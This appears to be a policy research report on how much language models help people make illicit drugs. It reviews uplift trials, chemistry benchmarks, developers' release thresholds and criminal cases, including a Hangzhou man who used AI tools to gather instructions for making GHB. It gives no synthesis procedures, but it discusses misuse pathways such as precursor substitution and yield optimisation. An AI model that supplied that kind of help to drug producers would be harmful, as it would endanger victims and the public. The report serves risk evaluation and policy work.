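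Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled the cloning task, and they expect trials with newer models to find more uplift. Better planning would help more people reach the laboratory with a workable method. It wouldn't necessarily raise the share of those people who then succeed, which was 41%, though better troubleshooting might. Users also improve as they learn what to ask and when to send a photograph. The 1.42-fold estimate is therefore probably too low for a current model, but nobody has measured by how much.

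The baseline for comparison has also changed. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to eight months. If that is roughly right, anyone can now download a model at least as good as those in the trial, and so get the help that Hong and colleagues measured. A company deciding whether to release a new model in late 2026 therefore needs to know how much its model adds to what people can already get from open-weight models. No public laboratory trial has made this comparison.

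### What carries over to illicit chemistry

Each trial changed people's access to information and dealt with the other inputs in its own way.

| Trial | Materials | Equipment | Practical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 test | Planned on paper | Planned on paper | Not tested |
| AISI, written protocols | Not needed | Not needed | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not needed | Computer only | Not tested |
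| Hong and colleagues | Supplied, but participants had to choose | Supplied without instructions | Left to participants |
| Los Alamos pilot | Supplied | Supplied | Left to participants, with hints from experts |

The two laboratory trials mainly leave out the difficulty of getting precursors. Both gave participants everything they needed, free and without legal risk, but the seizure record and the precursor shortages suggest that a lack of materials often limits drug producers. Suppose a trial of drug chemistry found the same 13.6-point gain as the cell culture task, but only 30% of people outside the laboratory could get materials and 80% had adequate equipment. If these factors multiply, the gain outside the laboratory would be about three points.

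Participants also worked in a proper laboratory, with safety staff close by and no reason to hide. A person working in a kitchen has to worry about smells, neighbours and fire, and may stop halfway for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Advice on avoiding these problems might help a producer, but neither laboratory trial could have measured that benefit.

The Active Site trial also provided participants with chemical analysis. During the cloning task, they could submit samples every day and learn within 24 hours exactly what they had made. The chemistry students in Sinaloa would have valued that service highly, and a novice cook has nothing like it. Its absence could reduce uplift, since a model can't diagnose a failure without data, or increase it, if a model's educated guess is the only feedback available.

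The control group also had less help than many real producers. Its members had to work alone, and they could read forums but not post questions or email anyone. Small producers often learn from friends, and organised groups hire specialists. A model would probably add less for people with that kind of help than it did for the participants in these trials.

Nearly all the laboratory participants were novices, so the results are weak evidence about the other two kinds of producer. An experienced cook could get more from the model by asking sharper questions and rejecting bad answers, but would also need it less often. The paid volunteers may also have been less determined than someone who expects to make money from the product, although many people who try to make drugs presumably give up in less than eight weeks.

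The percentages from biology shouldn't be applied to chemistry, because the work is also different. Keeping cells alive for weeks takes patience and cleanliness, while a chemical reaction may be over in hours and can injure a person who gets it wrong. Chemistry probably does follow the same pattern, with large gains when the product is a document, smaller and less certain gains when a beginner has to make something, and a good part of the shortfall due to wrong advice that newer models may correct.

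### A safe trial in chemistry

A chemistry trial could fill much of this gap without involving illegal drugs. The Los Alamos researchers suggest five criteria for choosing a task, with safety first. The task must not use hazardous materials, and likely mistakes must not create any. This rules out many chemistry tasks, because two harmless substances can make a harmful one and a model may recommend a combination the organisers didn't plan. The organisers would therefore need to check how the supplied materials react with each other, keep all other materials out of the room, and have a chemist with authority to stop the work watch every participant.

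Participants should make a harmless compound that students make in supervised classes, by a route not closely related to that of any controlled drug. This conflicts with another criterion, that the task should represent the real threat. The compromise is a task that requires the same general skills, such as following several steps in order, recognising a failure and purifying a product, but uses different chemistry.

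Participants would be adults with no laboratory training, assigned at random to one of four arms:

- **Search:** the internet with AI-written answers blocked.
- **Older open-weight model:** the internet and a model that anyone could already download.
- **New model:** the internet and the model under assessment.
- **Human tutor:** the internet and an experienced chemist who can watch and answer questions.

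The difference between the first and second arms is what freely available AI already adds. The difference between the second and third is what the new release adds, which is the figure a developer needs. The tutor arm shows how much good help of any kind could achieve. If people with a tutor rarely succeeded, a poor result for the model would mean the task was too hard for the time allowed. If the tutored group succeeded far more often than the model group, the tutor must be providing something the model isn't, such as a demonstration.

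Each participant would write a plan and then carry it out. Chemists would score the plans without knowing who had access to a language model. Because the same people would do both tasks, the trial would directly measure the gap between written and physical work. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend dividing a task into segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. In chemistry, a participant who spoiled the first step would receive a correct sample and continue. The organisers could then see which steps a model helps with.

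The main outcome would be whether participants made a minimum amount of product at a minimum purity, with an instrument measuring unlabelled samples. Yield, purity, time and number of attempts would show gains in scale and quality, which matter more for organised groups. To imitate a common problem in the drug trade, the organisers could include an ingredient that doesn't work, after checking that the fault is harmless, and see who discovers it.

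### How many people it would need

Suppose 5% of people succeed with search and the organisers want to detect a rise to 10% with the new model. A standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p̄ is their average, z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test and wanted a 90% chance of detection, which makes z₁ 1.645 and z₂ 1.282. With the success rates they expected, the formula gives about 75 people per arm, the sample they planned. With success rates of 5% and 10%, it gives 474 per arm.

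| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Rates that Hong and colleagues planned for | 18.8% and 40.4% | 75 |
| New model against search | 5% and 10% | 474 |
| New model against older open-weight model | 8% and 10% | about 3,500 |
| Human tutor against search | 5% and 20% | 82 |
| New model against search, one easier step | 40% and 60% | 106 |

Four arms of 474 people make 1,896 in total. Hong and colleagues ended up using a more cautious test because so few participants succeeded, and that test would need about 510 people per arm. A stricter threshold to allow for three separate comparisons would need about 640 per arm. For comparison, the Active Site trial had 153 participants, and a similar trial on cyberattacks, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had 157.

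Developers most need to compare a new model with an older open-weight one, but this comparison is the least practical to run. If the older model already raises success to 8%, showing that the new one raises it to 10% would take about 3,500 people in each of those two arms. Trials that find no significant difference between two successive models are usually too small to detect one.

Such a trial would also take two years if a laboratory handled 153 people every eight weeks, because 1,896 people would need 13 rounds. By then, the "new" model would be older than those in the Active Site trial are today. The trial would be considerably shorter if the synthesis took two or three days, or if the organisers measured success at individual steps and not only the finished product. With about 106 people per arm, they could detect a rise in the success rate on a single step from 40% to 60%, then use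 the results for separate steps to estimate the chance of completing the whole process. That estimate would depend on how failures at different steps are related, which the trial could check among the people who attempted every step.

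## Model tests and developers' risk assessments in chemistry

A trial large enough to measure what one new model adds could take two years. Developers decide on releases sooner than that, so they mostly test the model by itself. These tests show what the model can answer or plan, but the developer still has to judge what a person could do with it, usually by comparing it with existing models.

### Tests of chemical knowledge

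WMDP-Chem is the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Its 408 questions cover topics such as synthesis, procurement, purification and analysis. The experts who wrote them left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish and asked about more basic or related knowledge instead. The score usually quoted for human experts is 43.3%.

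The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives recent scores for open-weight models. The AI company Reflection published it in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5% and Kimi K3 77%, so the top three were within about five questions of each other. Beam scored 62.4% and the weakest model 58.6%. All the models Reflection tested beat the expert score, and anyone can download them.

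Raw scores understate the gap, because someone who knows nothing can get 25% by guessing among four options. If a test-taker knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k)/4

On this assumption, the experts answered about 24% of the questions correctly without guessing, compared with 50% for Beam and 71% for GLM-5.3. These estimates are rough because people can often rule out one or two wrong options without knowing the right one.

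The scores could be too high or too low. The questions are public, so they may have been in a model's training data. But Reflection took whichever letter a model assigned the highest probability immediately after the question, without letting it reason first, and models that normally reason before answering might score higher if allowed to. Scores that other developers obtain by a different method aren't directly comparable.

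The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its chemistry questions private, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers. The questions cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques, and experts average 48%. The headline finding in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is that models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in both chemistry and biology, but the text beneath it more cautiously describes chemistry as "fast catching up".

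The experts in these comparisons have varied backgrounds. AISI's baselines come from people with doctorates or equivalent experience, which could mean four years in biosecurity policy. A specialist tested on a whole science will also miss many questions that a colleague with a different specialty would find easy. For some of its baselines, SecureBio, which writes biology tests, gave biologists questions in their own fields. A model that beats a general expert baseline has broader recall than one person but may still be worse than a chemist at that chemist's own job.

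Both tests mainly concern information. Even a question about procurement shows only what a model knows about obtaining materials.

### Protocols, troubleshooting and real reactions

AISI acknowledges that knowledge is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give, so it also tests whether models can write protocols and troubleshoot experiments. It reports considerable progress in both. These tests come closer to measuring practical skill, because the model must work out what to do in a particular situation.

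Many of the public troubleshooting tests are in biology. On text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which require selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one, experts scored 21.1% and Beam scored 52%. But when ten novices spent five hours writing a laboratory plan with an early version of Beam, nine of them scored zero. As in the Active Site trial, the novices had to work out for themselves what to ask.

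In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested language models' chemistry against results from their company's laboratory. The first part of the benchmark has 800 questions about the structure and properties of single molecules, and leading models generally did well on it. The second part has 640 reactions of eight types, and half of the reactions had worked. Models predict whether each reaction worked from its ingredients and conditions. In a third part, models are given two versions of a reaction that differ only in the catalyst, only one of which worked, and pick the better catalyst.

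Models did much worse at predicting real laboratory results. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on their laboratory's data, and it beat every language model on seven of the eight reaction types. Only Claude Opus 5 beat it on the eighth. No language model was significantly better than a coin toss at choosing catalysts. More reasoning time didn't help much and often made the predictions worse. Most models overestimated how many reactions would work.

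The comparison favours the statistical model because it had learned from experiments in the same laboratory, but a cook who has run a process many times has a similar advantage. The language models in the study were also a few months older than the best available in December 2026, so newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

| Test | What it asks | Input it mainly concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
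| WMDP-Chem | Multiple-choice questions related to weapons | Information | Open-weight models 58.6–78.2%, experts 43.3% |
| AISI's chemistry questions | Knowledge, experiment design and technique | Information, some skill | Best models above the experts' 48%, according to AISI's headline |
| Wang and colleagues, molecules | Structure and properties | Information | Leading models generally strong |
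| Wang and colleagues, outcomes | Whether a real reaction worked | Practical judgement | Nearly always worse than a simple statistical model |
| Wang and colleagues, catalysts | Which of two catalysts worked | Practical judgement | No better than chance |

None of these tests gives a model or its user any precursors or equipment, and none checks whether a person can carry out the work.

### A language model with a robotic laboratory

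Even if a model can't tell which of two catalysts will work, it can help someone who is able to try both. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* described a project that let a model try options on a large scale. OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI system with a robotic laboratory run by the company Molecule.one, and asked the model to improve one of several reactions used to make medicines.

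The most successful proposal concerned a reaction that joins molecules through a carbon–nitrogen bond, a common feature of medicines. GPT-5.4 chose a version that usually gives poor yields and suggested a kind of additive that might help. Over two rounds and 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. In the second round, a much cheaper additive worked almost as well. When chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, yields improved in 11 and more than doubled in eight of those.

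This was the same general type of reaction as one of the eight that Wang and colleagues used, and every language model they tested, including the newer GPT-5.5, predicted its outcomes worse than their statistical model did. The two results are compatible because the project needed only a good idea somewhere in a long list, while the benchmark required the right answer each time. GPT-5.4 produced and ranked thousands of proposals, and people picked four to test. The laboratory's results supported three and disproved one.

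The speed came from the robots, which ran more reactions than a chemist doing three every day could run in nine years. Maria also turned GPT-5.4's general plans into detailed instructions, measured the products and returned the results in a form that GPT-5.4 could use for the next round. Those measurements were needed to determine whether GPT-5.4's idea had worked.

The stock of materials let the system try ten additives with many combinations of starting materials, which showed where the improvement held and where it failed. Materials can limit the work even in a well-funded laboratory with a capable model. In an earlier project on making proteins with an automated laboratory, OpenAI observed that at thousands of reactions, "the cost of reagents becomes the limiting factor".

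Human chemists wrote the prompts used to steer GPT-5.4 and grade its ideas, and chose which proposals to test. They also corrected experimental plans, prepared supplies and confirmed the result by hand. In their largest correction, they replaced a solvent that they feared would react with some of the chemicals being compared. Someone without training in chemistry might not have noticed the problem. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski's account from Molecule.one's side, describes the system as working "largely autonomously". OpenAI calls it near-autonomous and says that human judgement remained essential.

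A similar improvement would mainly help an illicit producer increase output. Raising the yield from 16.6% to 25.2% would give about 50% more product from the same starting materials, which would be valuable to a group short of precursors. But this reaction was known for poor yields and had plenty of room to improve, while large drug producers have had years to refine their processes. A producer interested in one product wouldn't need 10,080 reactions, since many of those tested how widely the finding applied, but would still need reliable measurements and enough precursors for experiments. An organised group is much more likely than a novice to have both.

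The project shows that a 2026 model can contribute original ideas to practical chemistry when a laboratory is available to test them. It had no comparison group of chemists using the same robots without GPT-5.4, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the model. OpenAI says the work did not involve harmful compounds and is not evidence that the system could help make them.

### How Reflection assessed Beam

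Comparing Beam with existing models was central to Reflection's release decision. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for chemical weapons, which means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the threat, relative to comparable open-weight models. It chose this rating because Beam's chemical knowledge was similar to that of other open-weight models and remained at the level of public science. It also considered the real-world obstacles to misuse and the wide availability of similar capabilities.

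The scores support part of this. Someone who wants answers to questions like those in WMDP-Chem can already download GLM-5.3, which scored almost 16 percentage points higher than Beam, so Beam adds little for that purpose. Crediting Beam with everything a novice could learn from it would be unreasonable when a better source is already free.

WMDP-Chem was the only test of chemical ability in Reflection's assessment of Beam, apart from an outside evaluation whose results are not given in the chemical section. Reflection warns that the test does not show whether a model can apply its knowledge in a task with several steps, so a middling score doesn't rule out that ability. Reflection's conclusion that Beam brings "no gain in scale, sophistication, or accessibility" goes well beyond what a multiple-choice test can measure.

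A model's rank can also change from test to test. Among the 13 models in Reflection's biology comparison, Beam came eighth on general molecular biology but first, by a small margin, on practical questions about human pathogens. Beam's rank on chemical knowledge is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank on chemical troubleshooting, which Reflection did not report. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. A cheaper model could reach more people even if it offers no more knowledge than its competitors.

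Reflection's biological assessment included a small human trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3. Because most participants in both groups scored zero, Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial had no group working without a model, so it could not measure the uplift from either. Reflection did no comparable trial in chemistry.

### What the system cards say about chemistry

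The largest closed-model developers publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks but rarely separate chemistry from biology. Anthropic judges the two together against two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 covers novel weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

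Anthropic also concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still tended to overrate the originality of its ideas.

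These results suggest that the model saves a lot of time on planning, but they provide little evidence that it produces workable plans. They are also estimates and opinions, since no group attempted the same scenarios without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell how much higher the number would have had to be to trigger the threshold.

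OpenAI also groups chemistry with biology. In November, it rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). But the main evaluation headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) refer to "High biological capabilities" and "Critical biological capabilities". The new tests described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are also biological. In one, a model has to predict the results of unpublished biology experiments, much like Wang and colleagues' test on chemical reactions.

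OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life-sciences model, similarly lists tests of protocols, virology troubleshooting and protein function under "Biological and Chemical", and puts medicinal chemistry separately among the beneficial capabilities. A joint rating of High is therefore weak evidence about chemistry in particular, because the biological results alone could have produced it.

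Google DeepMind uses a still broader category that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes tests for the first level of uplift in this category. The tests include the WMDP chemistry questions and open-ended questions that specialists assess, and the result was below the early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also groups the four risks in one domain, and the company's later *Frontier Safety Framework* still has no separate level for chemistry.

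All these thresholds concern weapons or other severe harm. OpenAI, for example, defines its category by whether a model could reduce the barriers to making and using biological or chemical weapons. Ratings against these thresholds therefore don't show how much uplift a model gives illicit drug producers. A model could help many small producers without approaching a threshold, and a model above one might add little to a drug trade that already has experienced people and established methods.

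### The moving baseline

Developers differ in what they compare a new model with. Meta begins its assessments by identifying a reference class of comparable models, as Reflection did. Anthropic often refers to its own earlier models. It noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier, and that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already generally available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers of open-weight models should base release decisions on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk rather than on precedent.

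The argument for comparing a model with the latest open-weight model is that this matches the developer's decision about whether to release it. Withholding a model prevents little if people can download an equally useful one, and its developer isn't responsible for what other companies have already released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the objection that small increases can add up to a large one.

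Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of novices can complete a chemistry task using the web as it was in 2021. Six open-weight models are then released, and each model's developer considers a gain of five percentage points large enough to matter.

| Latest release | Novices who succeed | Gain over the previous open model | Gain over the 2021 web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | – | – |
| Model A | 4% | 2 points (over the web) | 2 points |
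| Model B | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Model C | 9% | 3 points | 7 points |
| Model D | 11% | 2 points | 9 points |
| Model E | 14% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Model F | 16% | 2 points | 14 points |

Against the moving baseline, every release passes. Against the fixed one, the total becomes material with model C and reaches 14 points with model F, by which time novices are eight times as likely to succeed as they were in 2021. The two columns contain the same information, because the individual gains add up to the total:

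(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀

With a moving baseline, the result also depends on how developers divide their progress into releases. If one company had gone straight from model C to model E, the gain would have been five points and the release would have counted as material. Because it released model D in between, neither release did, although novices end up with the same help.

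Small increases are also much harder to measure. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a trial would need about 5,500 people in each group to show that model F raises success from 14% to 16%, but only about 70 in each to show the full rise from 2% to 16%. A single trial against the old baseline could therefore detect a large effect that a series of trials between successive models had missed.

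A fixed baseline can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a seventh developer releases model G, with which 10% of novices succeed. The release looks material because that is eight percentage points above the 2021 web, but model F is already free and helps more. Withholding model G would protect nobody unless it were cheaper or easier to use than model F. Beam's position on WMDP-Chem resembles model G's, so Reflection's comparison was sensible for deciding on a single release, although it doesn't show how much all the open-weight models together have added.

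Thresholds based on fixed levels of ability can hide growth between one level and the next. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical capabilities in July 2025, as a precaution and without definitive evidence, and GPT-6.2 had the same rating 16 months later. In Anthropic's exercise, the graders' estimate of the time saved rose from 8.4 to 15 working days between two models, but the CB-2 decision didn't change.

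Intermediate levels would reveal some of this growth. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's 2026 update added levels that prompt an assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical. Developers could also publish both columns of the table for each release, using the first to inform the release decision and the second to show governments how far the total had risen.

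The second column is useful only if the test and the standard stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so judgements from before and after August 2026 may not be comparable. Researchers would also have to keep the same chemistry task for years, even if it came to seem easy for the newest models.

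## Recorded uses of language models in illicit chemistry

Criminal cases show what people have done with language models in practice, whereas tests and trials measure what a model could contribute under conditions that researchers choose. But police and prosecutors collect evidence to prove a crime, and they have little reason to work out how much a chatbot helped.

### The Hangzhou prosecution

In October 2026 prosecutors in Hangzhou, China, made public the conviction of a man who had used AI to find out how to make an illegal drug. The fullest account is *为翻看交往对象手机，杭州男子竟自制“听话水”！法院判了* (许, 2026), a local news report written jointly with the prosecutors' office. The man, identified only as Sun, suspected the woman he was dating of seeing other people and wanted to put her to sleep so that he could look through her phone. He had learned about GHB, a sedative that criminals use to incapacitate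 victims, from popular-science videos. Between 2024 and June 2025 he used AI tools to gather instructions from several sources, bought equipment and materials online, and made a solution containing the drug at home.

Police arrested Sun in January 2026 after routine checks turned up a suspicious lead. According to 张's (2026) report for the Shanghai news site The Paper, *男子用AI自行调配“听话水”，称想让女友昏睡后翻看其手机，因犯制造毒品罪获刑4个月*, a court sentenced him that September to four months' detention and fined him 1,000 yuan.

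There is strong evidence that Sun made the drug. He confessed, and forensic examiners found GHB in every sample of the solution. The solution weighed less than 60 grams in total, but neither report gives its purity. The evidence that he used AI is reasonably good, since it comes from the prosecutors. There is almost no evidence of what the AI contributed. Neither report names the tool, quotes a conversation, or mentions whether Sun had studied chemistry.

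Both reports describe Sun using AI to collect instructions, and a newspaper commentary, 齐鲁晚报's *自制“听话水”获刑，AI该不该为危险配方“留门* (2026), describes him using it to search for them. 许 adds that he followed steps he had found online. By these accounts, the tool served roughly as a search engine. The headline of 张's article describes Sun as using AI to mix the drug, which implies a larger role than the article's text supports.

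Sun could therefore probably have found the information through ordinary search, with enough patience. He had up to a year and a half, which is plenty of time for reading and failed attempts. But the AI may also have helped him choose between procedures or understand a failure, which would count as uplift but would not appear in a summary of the case.

Better information could also have mattered to Sun, because he evidently had no trouble buying the materials and equipment he needed. The commentary examines why the video platforms, the AI tool and the online sellers all failed to stop him. The videos may have mattered as much as the AI, because without them he might never have thought of making the drug.

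### The Narcotics Control Board's forecast

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors the UN drug treaties, predicted in its *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025) that traffickers "will probably find ways to use artificial intelligence" to identify new precursors and stay ahead of controls. In March 2025, news outlets reported this prediction as a claim that criminal groups were already using AI to find alternative chemicals for making drugs.

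The sentence before that one is more ambiguous. The Board expects manufacturers' use of AI to limit the success of efforts to predict which chemicals they will turn to next, which could be read to mean that some of them already use it. The chapter gives no footnote, case or data for either sentence, although it cites sources for many of its other claims. Its stated purpose includes exploring "forecasted scenarios".

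Others restated the forecast as present fact. UN Geneva wrote in *‘Rapid expansion’ of synthetic drugs reshaping illicit markets, UN anti-narcotics body warns* that criminal groups "use artificial intelligence to find alternative chemicals". Within a day of the Board's report coming out, Village Voice News (2025) wrote that they "have even begun leveraging artificial intelligence". The report and these two articles all rest on one unsupported prediction, so they are not three separate sources for the claim.

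The Board has better evidence that producers get their knowledge from other people. It cites laboratory raids in Nigeria and South Africa that revealed Mexican groups were involved, and it expects producers in South-East Asia to seek similar partners for new precursors and higher yields.

The prediction about AI may still be right. Producers were replacing controlled chemicals with designer precursors years before public chatbots existed, and a model that proposes chemical structures could speed up the first step, finding a substitute. Someone would still have to get the substance made and check that it works. The Board advises governments to use machine learning in the same way, to identify likely substitutes before traffickers do. Both sides might then arrive at similar lists, but traffickers can act on theirs immediately. International controls require a slow assessment and take effect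 180 days after the UN notifies governments of the decision.

A new precursor in seizures, like a change of route, would not by itself show that a model had helped. Better evidence would be a record on a producer's computer of a model suggesting the chemical before it first appeared in seizures.

The Board also discusses AI at length as a tool for the authorities. American customs officers use machine learning to detect precursors and pill presses, and in 2024 Europol and the EU's drugs agency were planning to use AI more to monitor the European drug market. These passages concern the authorities' use of AI, but someone searching for "AI" and "drug production" could easily mistake them for evidence about producers.

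Xinhua's *UN chief calls for harnessing technology to stop drug cyber-trafficking* (2026) summarises UNODC's finding that traffickers are "exploiting technologies and global instability" to introduce new drugs. "Technologies" might include AI, but could equally mean online markets or encrypted messages. UNODC also found five times as many types of drug in seizures in 2024 as before 2000, but public chatbots were not available to help invent new drugs for most of that period.

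Physical supply continued to matter. Mishra (2026), writing for UN News about the Board's next annual report, describes how an international warning system blocked a shipment of a fentanyl precursor in March 2025. The buyer already knew which chemical to order but still had to obtain it. The Board estimated that the shipment could have been used to make up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses.

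### A medicine made in a garage

In September 2026 a legal project attracted attention as an example of what an individual can now do with AI. *Man Announces That He Has Synthesized a New Schizophrenia Treatment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a post on X in which Douglas Yao, a biochemist, showed a vial of yellow powder and presented it as a new drug for schizophrenia. "It was designed by ChatGPT, and I synthesized it," he wrote, adding that he had done so in a laboratory he built in his garage. On his web page, Yao says he used AI to design several thousand molecules over the past year, taught himself synthetic chemistry, made a hundred of the molecules and began testing them in cells and mice.

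This is weaker evidence of success than the Hangzhou case, where a court had forensic tests of Sun's solution. A photograph of a powder can't show what the powder is. If Yao did all of this within the year, he averaged about two new compounds a week. That pace would be remarkable for a beginner, which is a good reason to ask for measurements.

The story also contains several claims that each need their own proof. A chat log could show that ChatGPT proposed the molecule, chemical analysis could show that Yao made it, and only further testing could show that it treats anything. Yao was a biochemist, not a novice, and he credits ChatGPT with the design and himself with the synthesis. Even if every claim is true, the story doesn't show that a model taught him laboratory work.

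If an independent laboratory confirmed the compounds, the case would show that someone with related training can quickly acquire a good deal of practical skill outside an institution. An illicit producer would have a harder time than Yao, who could buy materials openly, talk about his work and ask other chemists for help.

### Why a case shows use and not uplift

A case file has no baseline for measuring how much AI helped. Sun used AI and made the drug, but nobody can observe whether Sun would have succeeded with only a search engine.

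Knowing the average uplift would help, though not enough to settle an individual case. Suppose a model raises people's chance of success from *p₀* to *p₁* and never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Then the share of successful users who needed the model is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If using a model raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%, half of the successful users needed it, compared with one in six if it raises the chance from 50% to 60%. A prosecutor's summary of a successful user's case could look the same either way.

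Counting the cases that involve a language model doesn't show how much models help, because many people use chatbots for everything. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a drug, and 400 of them use a model. If the model makes no difference and 5% of everyone succeeds, 20 users and 30 non-users will succeed. The model will then appear in 40% of the successful cases without having caused any of them. If it doubles its users' chance of success, that share rises to 57%. An analyst who saw only the 57% could not tell whether the model had helped or whether 57% of everyone who tried had used one.

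The cases that become public are not a random sample. Newspapers have reason to report unusual cases, and in 2026 a drug maker who used AI was more newsworthy than one who used a book. A man who announces a success in his garage may go viral, while people who ruin their materials and give up seldom say so publicly. Investigators can read the chat logs only of the illicit producers they catch. AI companies may have the logs of many others, but they usually can't see whether those users went on to make anything.

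Failed attempts at production do sometimes reach court. 凤凰网安徽's *安徽检察机关依法打击毒品犯罪典型案例！* (2026) includes a case, with no reported use of AI, in which seven people set up a factory to make a drug precursor. The group had a financier, a site manager, labourers and a hired technical adviser. They produced several batches, but tests found none of the intended chemical in them. Prosecutors blamed a flaw in the process and charged the production as an attempt. Some of the suspects changed their statements after learning the test results, which suggests they had believed the batches contained the chemical.

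Sun succeeded working alone with an AI tool, while the Anhui group failed with an expert's help. This does not show that the tool was better than the expert, because the substances were different and one may have been much harder to make. The Anhui case shows that a group with materials, equipment and paid help can still fail because it lacks a working method. It also shows that a case file can record who did what, what went wrong and what the product actually was.

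### What investigators could record

A court needs to know that a defendant made a drug, not whether he could have made it without a chatbot. Sun admitted his guilt and accepted punishment, so the court had even less reason to examine this. Police could still collect most of the missing information with little effort when they already have the person's phone and computer.

| What to record | What it would help to show | What the Hangzhou reports give |
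|---|---|---|
| Prior skill, including training, earlier attempts and knowledgeable friends | The person's baseline | Unemployed, with nothing on training |
| Other sources, with the time of each visit | Whether the model supplied anything the person didn't already have | Videos and online instructions, in no clear order |
| The model, its version and the full conversation, including refusals | What help the model gave | Unnamed "AI tools" |
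| Errors that the model corrected or caused | Whether its advice changed the result | Nothing |
| Failed attempts and the time between them | How much the person learned through practice | A period of up to a year and a half |
| Identity, purity and yield of the product | The scale and quality of the success | Identity confirmed, purity and yield missing |

The order of events is particularly useful. If the browser history shows that Sun had opened a complete set of instructions before he first asked the AI, the AI didn't find them for him. If he failed several times, asked the AI about the failures and succeeded on the next attempt, he may have succeeded because of its advice. A chemist could compare that advice with what he did, much as Rodriguez and colleagues compared chat logs with laboratory notebooks. Investigators should rely on the logs more than on the defendant's account, since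 he might exaggerate the AI's role to look less responsible.

A chemist with authorised access could estimate what the defendant would have found without the tool by putting his questions to a search engine with AI answers turned off, and to an open-weight model that was available at the time. If both gave help equivalent to what he received, the tool probably added little information. The test would cover only one person, and it would not show whether he would have persisted through a slower search.

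With enough files, researchers could compare successful and failed attempts. In the example where a model doubles the chance of success, 40 users and 30 non-users succeed, while 360 users and 570 non-users fail. The odds ratio is

(40 / 30) ÷ (360 / 570) ≈ 2.1

which is close to the true doubling. This works even if police catch one in ten successful producers and only one in a hundred of those who fail, because both parts of each fraction shrink by the same factor. The success rate in police files would be badly wrong, but the comparison between users and non-users would survive.

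The comparison would be invalid if using a model changed a producer's chance of getting caught, for example by reducing contact with other people. Users might also differ from non-users in skill, so investigators need to record it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling like this one, researchers would need about 120 successful attempts and 120 failed ones, all with reliable information on whether the person used a model.

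Prosecutors could share such records with researchers without publishing any chemistry or helping anyone else make the drug. For example, they could report that the model corrected a serious error at a late stage, that the same correction was available through ordinary search, and that the product had low purity.
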